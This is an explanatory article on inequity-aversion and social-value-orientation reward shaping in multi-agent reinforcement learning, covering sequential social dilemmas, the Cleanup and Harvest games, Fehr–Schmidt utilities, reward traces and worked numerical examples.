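# Inequity-aversion and social-value-orientation rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

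## What problem are these rewards meant to solve?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After every step, each agent receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions it learns to act in ways that increase that reward. When agents learn only from their own rewards, the group often does badly. For example, they may use up a shared resource, or none of them may do a chore on which everyone's rewards depend.

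One proposed remedy, borrowed from the study of human behaviour, adds to each agent's reward a term that depends on how the other agents are doing. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty from behavioural economics for earning more or less than others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses social value orientation, a term from social psychology for a person's preferred balance between their own reward and other people's. Both teams worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind and tested their agents in small video games, Cleanup and versions of Harvest, which later researchers have also used.

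### Agents, games and rewards

An agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. Learning adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to increase the expected sum of future rewards. The discount factor γ determines how much less later rewards count in that sum. At γ = 0.99, an apple that would add 1 if eaten now adds only 0.99^200, or about 0.13, if eaten 200 steps from now.

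The formal setting is a *partially observable Markov game*. It has a set of states (where every player stands, which apples are on the trees) and a set of actions for each player. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and everybody's joint action. An observation function fixes how much of the state each player sees, and each player has a reward function of its own. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, whatever the route by which the game got there. Player i looks for a policy that maximises

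V_i = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_i(t) ],

the expected discounted sum of its own rewards r_i(t). Nothing in this definition forces the players' rewards to agree or to conflict. In the games that matter here they do some of both.

Most of this research uses independent learners, meaning that each agent runs its own learning algorithm on its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This approach is simple, but as Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, it makes the environment non-stationary for each agent because the other agents are learning too. A policy that yields high reward early in training may yield low reward later, even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

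*Extrinsic reward* comes from the game itself, such as +1 for an apple. *Intrinsic reward* is a term that the designer adds, and in this literature it depends on the other agents' rewards. The agent learns from the sum of the two. Researchers measure the group's performance by extrinsic reward only, since otherwise a designer could raise the score by adding more intrinsic reward.

### When is a game a social dilemma?

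In the textbook social dilemmas, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma as Leibo and colleagues set it out, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Players therefore have two motives to defect: *greed*, because exploiting a cooperator gives 4 instead of 3, and *fear*, because defecting against a defector gives 1 instead of 0. Some games have only one of these motives. In Chicken, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives 0, exploiting a cooperator gives 4 and being exploited gives 1, so the only motive to defect is greed. In Stag Hunt, the same four outcomes give 4, 1, 3 and 0, so the only motive is fear.

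Whether people in a fishery cooperate depends on how much and where they fish over a season. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied labels such as "cooperate" to policies rather than single actions. They defined a *sequential social dilemma* as a game over many steps in which policies that benefit the individual leave the group worse off than mutual cooperation would. Their definition covered two players, and Hughes and colleagues extended it to N players.

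Take a set of cooperating policies and a separate set of defecting policies. Let ℓ of the N players cooperate while the rest defect. Write R_c(ℓ) for the average payoff of the cooperators and R_d(ℓ) for the average payoff of the defectors. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

1. R_c(N) > R_d(0). Players do better when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. R_c(N) > R_c(0). A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
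3. Fear, greed or both. Fear means R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is small, and greed means R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is large.

The notation is a little loose, because R_c(0) taken literally is the average payoff of the cooperators in a group that has none. The 0 and the i in the second and third conditions make sense if they count only the *other* players who cooperate, and Hughes and colleagues use them that way when they check the conditions on two-player games.

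A *Schelling diagram*, after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows all this at a glance. Suppose, to invent a case, that there are five players, and that each one who cooperates gives up 6 points and thereby adds 4 points to everybody's score, its own included. One player's payoff then depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four cooperate:

| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
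|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Payoff for defecting | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The diagram plots these two rows as curves. Full cooperation pays each player 14 and full defection pays 0, so the first condition holds. A lone cooperator gets −2, which is less than 14, so the second holds too. The defecting curve is higher at the left end (0 against −2), which is fear, and at the right end (16 against 14), which is greed. A player gains 2 by defecting whatever the others do, but if all five defect, the group's total falls from 70 to 0.

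Nobody can write down such payoff rows directly for a game with moving players and regrowing apples, so researchers have to create cooperators and defectors and measure what each earns. For Harvest, Hughes and colleagues prevented some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. For Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of these and other games, takes its cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and its defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. Its version of Cleanup shows greed, because apples grow only when at least three players clean, and once enough do, a defector earns more than the cleaners. Its open-field Harvest shows fear, because a single defector picks patches bare and ruins everyone else's yield.

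The accuracy of these curves depends on the policies used to produce them. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives diagrams for another open-source version of both games, in which even exploited cooperators earn more than anyone does when all defect, so fear of being exploited gives agents little reason to defect. Human play supports the broader claim that Cleanup is a dilemma. In the experiment reported in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), people who contributed more than their group's average collected fewer apples than their peers, and the Schelling diagram drawn from the participants' play met Hughes and colleagues' conditions.

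A sequential social dilemma is *intertemporal* if defection is the best choice in the short run. More exactly, whatever policies the rest of the group follows, for every sufficiently small k, the policy that earns the individual the most over the next k steps is a defecting one. The individual gains from defecting immediately, while the damage builds up later.

### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

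In the standard set-up, five players share a two-dimensional grid for an episode of 1,000 steps. Each player sees only a 15 × 15 window of squares around itself. It can move, turn and fire a beam, and it earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

*Cleanup* is a public-goods game, in which individuals must make a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone enjoys. McKee and colleagues use a grid of 25 × 18 squares, with an orchard in one part and a river in another. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the water. At that level no apples grow. Below it, the growth rate rises linearly as the waste falls. (The appendix to Hughes and colleagues' paper gives the growth probability as 0.125x, where x is the river's saturation with waste, which would make apples grow faster as waste increases. The main text gives the correct relationship.) Every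 episode starts with the waste just past the cut-off, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and works only at short range, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard.

*Harvest* is a commons game in which the resource already exists and each individual is tempted to take too much of it. A harvested apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two horizontal or vertical moves of its spot.

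| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

Apples grow back quickly in dense patches. In sparse patches, a single apple takes a fifth of the episode to grow back, and once the last apple in a neighbourhood is gone, nothing grows there until the game resets. In the starting layout, a few apples connect the patches, so a careful group must also leave those uneaten.

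McKee and colleagues use a variant, *HarvestPatch*, on a 24 × 26 grid. The regrowth radius is 3, and the apples lie in separate patches, with each apple inside the radius of all the others in its own patch and of none elsewhere. Whether a patch survives therefore depends only on its own apples. The dilemma is reduced to whether to eat the "endangered" apple, the last one left in a patch, and researchers can count how often each agent does so.

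All three games give players a *fining beam*, which they can use to punish free-riders. A hit takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, the value of fifty apples, while a miss has no penalty. Nobody receives the lost points, so each hit lowers the group's total by 51. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) used an older commons game with a "time-out" beam, which removed the target from play for 25 steps without changing either player's score. This difference affects comparisons with the older game, because a time-out stops the target from eating and gives the apples time to regrow, while a fined player can keep eating.

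### Why self-interested learners fail

Perolat and colleagues give good evidence that the agents do not fail because they are poor learners. They first trained one agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest sustainably. Then they trained a group. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents moved about fairly clumsily and the apples stayed plentiful. As the agents became efficient pickers, the stock collapsed earlier and earlier in each episode, until the group collected less than half as much as it had when acting at random. Yields later recovered, mainly because the agents learned to shoot each other with the time-out beam, which kept some of them off the field. Without the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

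Hughes and colleagues trace such failures to two obstacles. One is *collective action*. In Harvest, an agent that leaves the last apple on the tree gains nothing if a neighbour eats it a moment later, so restraint benefits the agent only if the others show it too. In Cleanup, a player who cleans the river helps apples grow for players who stay in the orchard, but if too few others join in, the river stays dirty and the effort achieves nothing. To cooperate, agents would have to change their policies together, but independent learners change theirs one at a time.

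The other obstacle is *temporal credit assignment*, the problem of working out which past action caused a present reward. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch receives +1 immediately, but the apples that would have grown there over the following hundreds of steps never appear, and other players would have eaten some of them anyway. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an apple 200 steps away counts for only 0.13, and if each of five players is equally likely to eat it, it counts for less than 0.03. In Cleanup, the cleaner's work produces apples somewhere else after a delay, and the cleaner has to walk back before it can eat one. A learning algorithm can therefore credit the walk for the apple at least as much as the cleaning. Other agents' exploration adds noise in both cases.

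In Cleanup, a group can fail completely when each agent learns only from its own reward. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, such groups finished with an average return of 0.

Far more capable agents can also fail in the commons. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested current large language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in variants of Cleanup and Harvest with partly hidden rules. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. Every team in the Harvest variant eventually exhausted the apples, even though the strongest model described the dilemma in its notes. The hidden rules make this test harder than plain Harvest, and three random configurations per model is a small sample, but the failure is hard to attribute to agents being too simple to understand the problem.

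### Why not pay everyone the group's total?

If every agent received the sum of everyone's rewards, individual and collective interest would coincide and the dilemma would vanish. The agents would still face a learning problem, which can be severe.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe the *lazy agent* problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In a two-player football team whose shared reward is the number of goals, one player may happen to become the better scorer. The team then does worse on average when the weaker player shoots than when it leaves the ball to its partner. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that would make it useful. It stays idle because the shared reward gives it no reason to change.

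Independent learners that share a team reward face a related difficulty called *spurious reward*. An agent receives reward for an apple that a teammate ate out of sight, and its learning algorithm credits whatever the agent was doing at the time. The problem gets worse in larger groups. If five agents eat equally, four-fifths of each agent's reward comes from apples its teammates ate.

Hughes and colleagues dismissed group reward as ineffective, largely on these grounds. They also objected that the collective reward may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and that agents trained on it adapt to their particular teammates. Finally, they wanted to know how cooperation can arise from individual motives, and a group reward gives agents a shared motive from the start.

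In the *SocialJax* experiments, sharing all rewards equally worked much better than pure self-interest in both Cleanup and open-field Harvest, so calling it "ineffective" is too strong. Guo and colleagues varied how much an agent gains from a point that another agent earns, relative to a point of its own, from 0 (each agent keeps its own reward) to 1 (all share equally). At ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, average returns were 0, 1,260, 1,780, 1,310 and 970 in Cleanup, and 67, 70, 283, 393 and 420 in Harvest. In Cleanup, full sharing did far worse than half-sharing, although the half-sharing result varied a good deal between runs (a standard deviation of 340). This may be because some individual incentive helps agents see what their own actions achieve, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. The results do suggest that rewards between pure self-interest and full sharing are worth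 looking for, and social preferences are attempts to find them.

### How to tell whether a group has done well

The return (the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode) is enough to describe most of a single agent's performance. When several agents have partly conflicting interests, no single number is enough, so researchers report a few measures.

*Collective return* is the group's total extrinsic reward. Because fines count against it, a group can eat many apples and still have a poor collective return, so Hughes and colleagues plot apples eaten separately for Harvest. *Sustainability* is the average step at which rewards arrive. It is about 500 when players eat steadily through a 1,000-step episode, and much lower when the apple supply collapses early. For Cleanup, they also count the waste cells that players clean.

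Other measures look at who gets what. The *equality score* is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. For N agents with returns R_1 to R_N it is

E = 1 − ( Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| ) / ( 2N Σ_i R_i ).

The equality score is 1 when all agents have the same positive return. If one of five agents takes everything, the score is 0.2, so the lowest possible score depends on the size of the group. Fines can easily produce negative returns, which make the scale invalid and may push the score below zero.

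McKee and colleagues add the *median return*, the return of the agent in the middle of the ranking. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, add the *lowest return* and *Nash welfare*, which is a geometric mean. In Cleanup and Harvest their formula comes to

NW = exp[ (1/N) Σ_i ln(1 + max(R_i, 0)) ] − 1.

For a fixed total it is highest when all returns are equal, and it drops steeply when any agent gets close to nothing.

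Two hypothetical groups of five agents show why the choice of measure matters. Both groups earn 500 in total. In group A, every agent earns 100. In group B, two agents earn 240 each, two earn 10 each, and one earns nothing.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 500 | 500 |
| Equality score | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Median return | 100 | 10 |
| Lowest return | 100 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 100 | 22 |

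The two groups have the same collective return, but Group B could easily be a Cleanup team in which three agents clean and two eat. The median reveals the inequality in this case, but it wouldn't in others. If three agents earned 160 each and two earned 10 each, the total would again be 500 and the median would be 160, higher than in the perfectly equal group. Equality (0.64) and Nash welfare (54) would still reflect the low returns of the other two agents.

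Measures of equality also depend on when returns are averaged. If agents take turns cleaning the river, their returns are unequal in any single episode but equal over many. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before computing their measures, so a group scores well if its members rotate the cleaning, but not if the same agents always do it.

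## How are inequity aversion and social value orientation written as rewards?

Hughes and colleagues took their penalty from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), in which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt tried to explain why people in laboratory games give away money they could keep or turn down money they could have. Fehr and Schmidt's formula covers a single decision with one payoff per player. In Cleanup and Harvest, players receive rewards at different moments over 1,000 steps, so researchers had to adapt the formula. Social value orientation raised the same difficulty, and researchers have turned it into two rewards that look similar but have quite different effects.

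### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

Suppose N players receive payoffs r_1 to r_N. Player i's *utility*, the value that the model assigns to this outcome for player i, is

U_i = r_i − [α_i / (N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β_i / (N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} max(r_i − r_j, 0).

The α term covers everyone who is ahead of player i (disadvantageous inequity, or "envy"), and the β term covers everyone who is behind (advantageous inequity, or "guilt"). Dividing by N − 1 turns the sums into averages, so the penalty doesn't grow just because the group is larger. The penalty depends directly only on the gaps between player i and each other player, not on the gaps among the others.

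Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β_i < 1 and β_i ≤ α_i. Because β is never negative, nobody in the model enjoys being ahead. Nobody destroys their own money just to reduce a lead either, because a player who is ahead of everyone and destroys one unit loses 1 but reduces the penalty for being ahead by only β, which is less than 1. The condition β_i ≤ α_i means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. Hughes and colleagues find mixed evidence for this assumption in people.

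Giving a point away reduces inequality more than burning it, because the recipient's score also rises. If the leader gives one point to another player, its lead over the recipient falls by 2 and its lead over everyone else falls by 1, which reduces its inequity penalty by βN/(N − 1). Since the leader also loses the point, its reward after the penalty rises only if β is above (N − 1)/N, which is 0.5 with two players and 0.8 with five.

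In a sweep over possible weights, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, an agent that leads all four others by 3 then has a penalty of

(0.05 / 4) × (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 0.15,

while an agent that trails all four by 4 has a penalty of

(5 / 4) × (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 20.

Envy is weighted a hundred times as heavily as guilt for the same difference in reward. In a one-shot game, a guilt weight (β) of 0.05 would hardly affect behaviour, because it is far too low to make a gift worthwhile.

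### When does fining a leader pay?

Envy can give an agent a reason to use the fining beam, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. If four agents have 10 points each and a leader has 15, a fine from one of the four lowers the leader's score to −35.

| Fining agent's position | Without the fine | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 10 | 9 |
| Penalty for trailing the leader | 6.25 | 0 |
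| Penalty for trailing the three bystanders | 0 | 3.75 |
| Penalty for being ahead of the former leader | 0 | 0.55 |
| Utility | 3.75 | 4.70 |

The fine raises the agent's utility by 0.95 overall. The agent gives up 1 point, which also puts it 1 point behind each of the three bystanders and lowers its utility by another 3.75. If the leader is G points ahead, where G is at most 49, fining changes the agent's utility by 1.2625G − 5.3625. This is positive once the lead exceeds about 4.25 points, so the agent gains by fining a leader who is 5 apples ahead but not one who is 4 ahead. For an agent with envy but no guilt, the threshold is 3.8 points.

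A higher α lowers the threshold, but never below 3, because falling 1 point behind each of three bystanders carries the same penalty as trailing one leader by 3. The threshold is much lower if the bystanders are already at least 1 point behind the agent. The agent is not penalized for losing part of its lead over them, so fining is worthwhile even when the leader is only 1.25 points ahead. A purely self-interested agent loses 1 point each time it fines another agent, so it can gain only if the fine changes what the others do later.

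In the example, the former leader now trails its attacker by 44 and the bystanders by 45, so it has a much stronger motive to fine than anyone had before. If its α is also 5, fining the attacker in return raises its utility by about 50. A group of envious agents can therefore end up fining each other.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Researchers gave learning agents social preferences long before 2018. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck argued in *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (2008) that systems of purely self-interested agents may not match people's expectations, because people care strongly about fairness. In *Human-inspired computational fairness* (2011), de Jong and Tuyls modelled human fairness mechanisms in learning agents that faced social dilemmas. Tuyls later joined Hughes's team, which pointed out that the Fehr–Schmidt formula applies directly only to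 *stateless* games, in which players choose, receive their payoffs, and carry nothing over to the next round.

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents seldom eat on the same step. If the formula compared rewards step by step, an agent's reward would be 1 higher than almost everyone else's whenever it ate an apple, and equal to theirs on the next step. The agent with the highest total reward would then receive the same guilt penalty for eating an apple as the agent with the lowest.

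Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent j a *reward trace*, a running sum in which older rewards count for less:

e_j(t) = γλ e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t).

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long the trace lasts. Each apple adds 1, and between apples the trace shrinks by the factor γλ per step. With γλ = 0.975, an apple's contribution halves in about 27 steps. An agent that eats one apple every ten steps has an average trace of 4, so the trace measures recent income. It resets to zero at the start of each episode.

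The agent learns from its own reward on the current step, minus penalties based on the traces:

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − [α_i / (N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − [β_i / (N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0).

Hughes and colleagues' paper misprints the β term by giving both traces the index j, so the formula subtracts agent j's trace from itself. The first should be agent i's trace, as it is above and in Mohamed and colleagues' version. The paper's first draft, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, also multiplied each trace by the reward on the current step. That would have removed the penalty on every step when nobody earned anything, but a trace is meant to carry the effect of past rewards into those steps.

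Hughes and colleagues also let every agent observe everyone's trace. Without the traces, an agent could not distinguish situations that look identical on the screen but carry different penalties depending on who ate in the last hundred steps.

A trace includes only past rewards, so an agent that has just spent fifty steps cleaning has a low trace even if it is about to eat many apples. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, also tried a forward-looking comparison, which replaces each trace with the agent's learned estimate of its future extrinsic reward.

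### Why β = 0.05 is less weak than it looks

Because an apple stays in the trace for many steps, the agent pays for the same lead again and again. Hughes and colleagues do not report what this adds up to, but the total follows from their formula. Suppose that an agent is ahead of everyone, eats one more apple and stays ahead. The apple increases its lead by 1 on that step, by γλ on the next, by (γλ)² on the one after, and so on. Discounting each later penalty by γ per step gives a total cost of

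β [1 + γ²λ + (γ²λ)² + …] = β / (1 − γ²λ).

The result depends heavily on λ, but Hughes and colleagues don't give its value. The closest published figure comes from a paper by Wang and colleagues, which uses the same two games and shares three authors with Hughes's paper. It multiplies the traces by 0.975 at each step and uses a γ of 0.99, which implies a λ of about 0.985.

| λ (with γ = 0.99) | Share of the trace kept per step | Penalty multiplied by | Total cost of one apple's lead, β = 0.05 |
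|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 8.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.941 | 14.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.985 | 0.975 | 28.8 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50.3 | 2.51 |

If Hughes and colleagues used a similar λ, eating an apple gave the leading agent 1 point but added 1.44 in later guilt penalties, so it would have done better not to eat. The penalty is 0.36 for each agent it leads, so for an agent with guilt alone, an apple is still worth eating when it leads one or two of the four others, but not when it leads three. The leader also has a reason to clean, because its future penalties fall by 0.36 whenever an agent behind it eats an apple. With a λ below about 0.97, an apple would always be worth more than the guilt it caused, and a β of 0.05 would only weaken an agent's incentive to eat.

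In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, agents with access to each other's true rewards stopped eating altogether if the penalty for being ahead was strong. The researchers attribute this to the backward-looking reward trace, because an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of a cleaner that is about to benefit.

The repetition makes the envy term very large. With α = 5 and the same λ, when one agent eats an apple, each agent that trails it loses about 36 points in total. An agent that eats an apple while trailing all four others gains 1 point of extrinsic reward and another 144 from reduced envy.

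Agents with equal incomes are still penalized, because they do not eat at the same moment. If five agents take strict turns, with one eating every second step, each gets an apple every ten steps. At any moment, the agents that ate most recently have higher traces than the others. With γλ = 0.975, each agent's guilt penalty averages 0.01 per step, a tenth of its income of 0.1. Its envy penalty at α = 5 averages about 1 per step, ten times its income. A strongly envious agent therefore learns mainly from its position relative to the others, and little from the reward for the apples themselves.

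Repetition also slightly affects the decision to fine. The agent's penalty for firing applies once, while the changes in relative standing last as long as the traces. If everyone earns at the same rate afterwards, the lead needed to make fining worthwhile falls from about 4.25 to about 3.5.

### Two rewards for social value orientation

McKee and colleagues start from the way in which reward is currently divided. They plot an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the mean reward of the others, r̄, on the vertical axis. The angle of the resulting point is the observed *reward angle*,

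θ_observed = arctan(r̄ / r_i).

An agent that receives everything is at 0°, an agent that receives as much as the average of the others is at 45°, and an agent that receives nothing while the others earn is at 90°. Each agent also has a preferred angle, θ_target, which is its social value orientation. The *target-angle SVO reward* subtracts a penalty for the distance between the two:

U_i = r_i − w |θ_target − θ_observed|.

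The weight w is 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. Following Hughes and colleagues, McKee and colleagues compute the angle from smoothed reward traces rather than the rewards of a single step.

Later work uses a simpler formula. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, take it from an earlier paper and define the *weighted-sum SVO reward* as

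r_i cos θ + r̄ sin θ.

The angle in this formula only sets the weights on the agent's own reward and the others' mean reward. The formula has no target division and no penalty.

This comparison of the two fixes an agent's own reward at 4 and varies the others' mean reward. The figures for the target-angle reward use w = 0.2 and assume the penalty measures angles in radians (90° is about 1.57).

| Reward when own reward is 4 | Others' mean 0 | Others' mean 1 | Others' mean 4 | Others' mean 8 |
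|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target angle, 0° | 4.00 | 3.95 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| Target angle, 45° | 3.84 | 3.89 | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| Target angle, 90° | 3.69 | 3.73 | 3.84 | 3.91 |
| Weighted sum, 0° | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Weighted sum, 45° | 2.83 | 3.54 | 5.66 | 8.49 |
| Weighted sum, 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

McKee and colleagues do not state the unit of the angles, but radians are much more plausible than degrees. In degrees, the penalty could reach 18 on a single step, while an agent can eat only one apple per step. In radians, the penalty cannot exceed 0.31 for the angles they used.

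At 45°, the target-angle reward is highest when the agent's own reward equals the others' mean. If the others' mean rises from 4 to 8 while the agent's own reward stays at 4, the target-angle reward falls, even though nobody earns less. The weighted-sum reward rises from 5.66 to 8.49, because at 45° it depends only on the sum of own reward and others' mean. Equality does not increase it, so an agent that earns 8 while the others earn nothing gets 5.66, the same as when everyone earns 4. Both formulas are called "prosocial" at this angle, but the target-angle version is closer to inequity aversion.

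The difference at 0° matters for experiments because researchers use 0° agents as the selfish baseline. A 0° agent is self-interested under the weighted sum, but under the target-angle reward it also loses reward whenever the others earn anything, which makes it somewhat competitive. In Cleanup, a 0° agent that cleans while the others eat has an observed angle near 90° and is penalized by up to 0.16 on every step. Ordinary self-interested agents also fail to clean, but this penalty gives McKee and colleagues' 0° agents an additional reason not to.

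At 90°, the weighted sum gives an altruist no reward for its own apples, whereas the target-angle reward still counts each apple at full value but subtracts a penalty if the agent's share is too large.

Group size affects the weighted sum because the formula uses the *mean* of the others' rewards. In a group of five, a point earned by one other agent has a weight of a quarter of sin θ. At 45°, an agent therefore values its own point four times as much as a point earned by any one other agent, and it gains from giving up an apple only if the others get more than four between them. The weighted sum is proportional to the group's total reward when tan θ equals 4, at about 76°. On the scale of the sharing ratio that Guo and colleagues varied in *SocialJax*, 45° corresponds to 0.25, 63° to 0.5 and 76° to full sharing.

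The two formulas also behave differently over time. Because the weighted sum is linear, its discounted sum over an episode is the agent's own discounted return times cos θ, plus the mean of the others' discounted returns times sin θ. It makes no difference whether the agents eat on the same step, so Madhushani and colleagues can omit traces. Mohamed and colleagues apply the weighted sum to traces, then multiply it by a weight and add it to the agent's ordinary reward. Their agents are therefore still rewarded for eating apples themselves, even at 90°.

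The target-angle reward needs traces, but an angle depends only on the ratio of two numbers. While nobody eats, all the traces shrink at the same rate, so the angle doesn't change. Suppose that a 90° agent in HarvestPatch eats the first apple of an episode. Its observed angle is 0°, so it receives the maximum penalty of 0.31 on every step until another agent eats. By the fourth step, the penalties add up to more than the apple's reward. The inequity-aversion penalty for the same apple would fade along with the trace.

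### When rewards are zero or negative

The observed angle works well only when rewards are positive. At the start of every Cleanup episode, no agent has earned a reward, so the formula divides zero by zero. McKee and colleagues give no rule for this case, so a programmer has to choose one.

Negative rewards cause a worse problem, because dividing one negative number by another gives a positive ratio. An agent with −4 in a group whose other members average −1 has the same observed angle, 14°, as an agent with 4 among others who average 1. If fines leave every agent at −40, the angle is 45°, the target for a prosocial agent. A version of the arctangent that takes the signs into account would distinguish these cases, but the program would then also have to measure the difference between angles the short way round the circle.

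Such cases are probably common early in training. With γλ = 0.975, an agent with an average trace of 4 has a negative trace for about 100 steps after a single fine of 50. McKee and colleagues report that their selfish populations began training with negative returns because the agents fined each other so often. If other populations started the same way, the angle was least reliable while the agents were learning their first behaviors. The weighted-sum reward avoids this problem because it only multiplies and adds.

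### Origins in psychology

The angle comes from *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games* (1973) by Griesinger and Livingston. They drew outcomes as points on a plane, with a person's own outcome on one axis and the other person's on the second. A person's motivation is a direction on this plane, and the person prefers the outcome that lies farthest along it. The distance of a point along direction θ is r cos θ + r̄ sin θ, so the weighted-sum reward matches their model more closely than the target-angle reward does, although McKee and colleagues used the target-angle reward first in their experiments.

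Psychologists call the full circle of directions the *SVO ring*. It includes individualism at 0°, prosociality at 45°, altruism at 90°, and competitiveness, where people gain when others lose, at negative angles. McKee and colleagues used only angles from 0° to 90°, while Madhushani and colleagues also trained agents at −15°.

Fehr–Schmidt preferences fit on the same ring, but their angle depends on whether the player is ahead or behind. For a player ahead of everyone, the utility simplifies to (1 − β)r_i + βr̄, which at β = 0.05 gives an angle of about 3°, or very slightly generous. For a player behind everyone, it becomes (1 + α)r_i − αr̄, which at α = 5 gives about −40°, or strongly competitive. Traces move both angles further from 0°. With λ at 0.985, an extra apple for the leader is worth −0.44 to it in total, and an extra apple for each of the others is worth 1.44 to it, which puts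 the leader at about 107°, past pure altruism.

McKee and colleagues also draw on *Interpersonal Relations* (1978) by the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. In their theory, the rules of a game set a *given matrix* of payoffs. Each player transforms it according to their own preferences and then acts on the result, the *effective matrix*. Intrinsic rewards perform the same transformation for a learning agent. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, the three rewards produce these payoffs for one player:

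| | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given matrix | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion (α = 5, β = 0.05) | 3 | −20 | 3.80 | 1 |
| Target angle (45°, w = 0.2) | 3 | −0.16 | 3.84 | 1 |
| Weighted sum (45°) | 4.24 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

With the weighted sum, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does, at any angle from just above 18° up to 90°. With the other two rewards at these weights, defection remains the better choice. Raising β above 0.25, or w above about 1.27, removes greed by making it worse to exploit a cooperator than to cooperate with one. The repeated penalties of a trace could easily add up to that much. But fear remains at any weight, and envy increases it, because cooperating with a defector produces an unequal result while mutual defection produces an equal one. The game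 then becomes a Stag Hunt, in which neither player gains by switching alone from mutual cooperation or from mutual defection.

Similarly, when nobody in a Cleanup group cleans, every agent has zero reward, so there is no inequality to penalise. Neither guilt nor envy gives an agent a reason to clean until some agent has eaten an apple.

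## What did inequity-averse agents learn to do?

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, some with guilt (advantageous inequity aversion), some with envy (disadvantageous inequity aversion) and some with neither. Both aversions raised cooperation, but each did so mainly in one of the two games, and they worked in quite different ways.

### Training the groups

Every agent learned by *asynchronous advantage actor-critic* (A3C), a standard algorithm in which one neural network produces both a policy and an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward still to come from state s. After k steps of play, the algorithm compares what happened with what the network predicted:

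A = u(t) + γu(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) u(t+k−1) + γ^k V(s_(t+k)) − V(s_t).

Here u is the extrinsic reward, minus the inequity penalties if the agent is inequity-averse. If A is positive, the action at step t led to a higher return than the network predicted, and the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations. Rewards within the k steps enter the sum directly. Later rewards count only through V, which the agent also has to learn, so distant consequences affect the policy slowly and with a lot of error. Twenty-four copies of each agent played in separate games at once to gather experience faster.

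The baseline group of five ordinary A3C agents failed to reach a good outcome in either game. Hughes and colleagues then tested guilt and envy separately, and varied how many of the five agents were inequity-averse.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain when all five agents have it | Small gain when all five agents have it |
| Envy | No gain | Large gain, even when only one agent has it |

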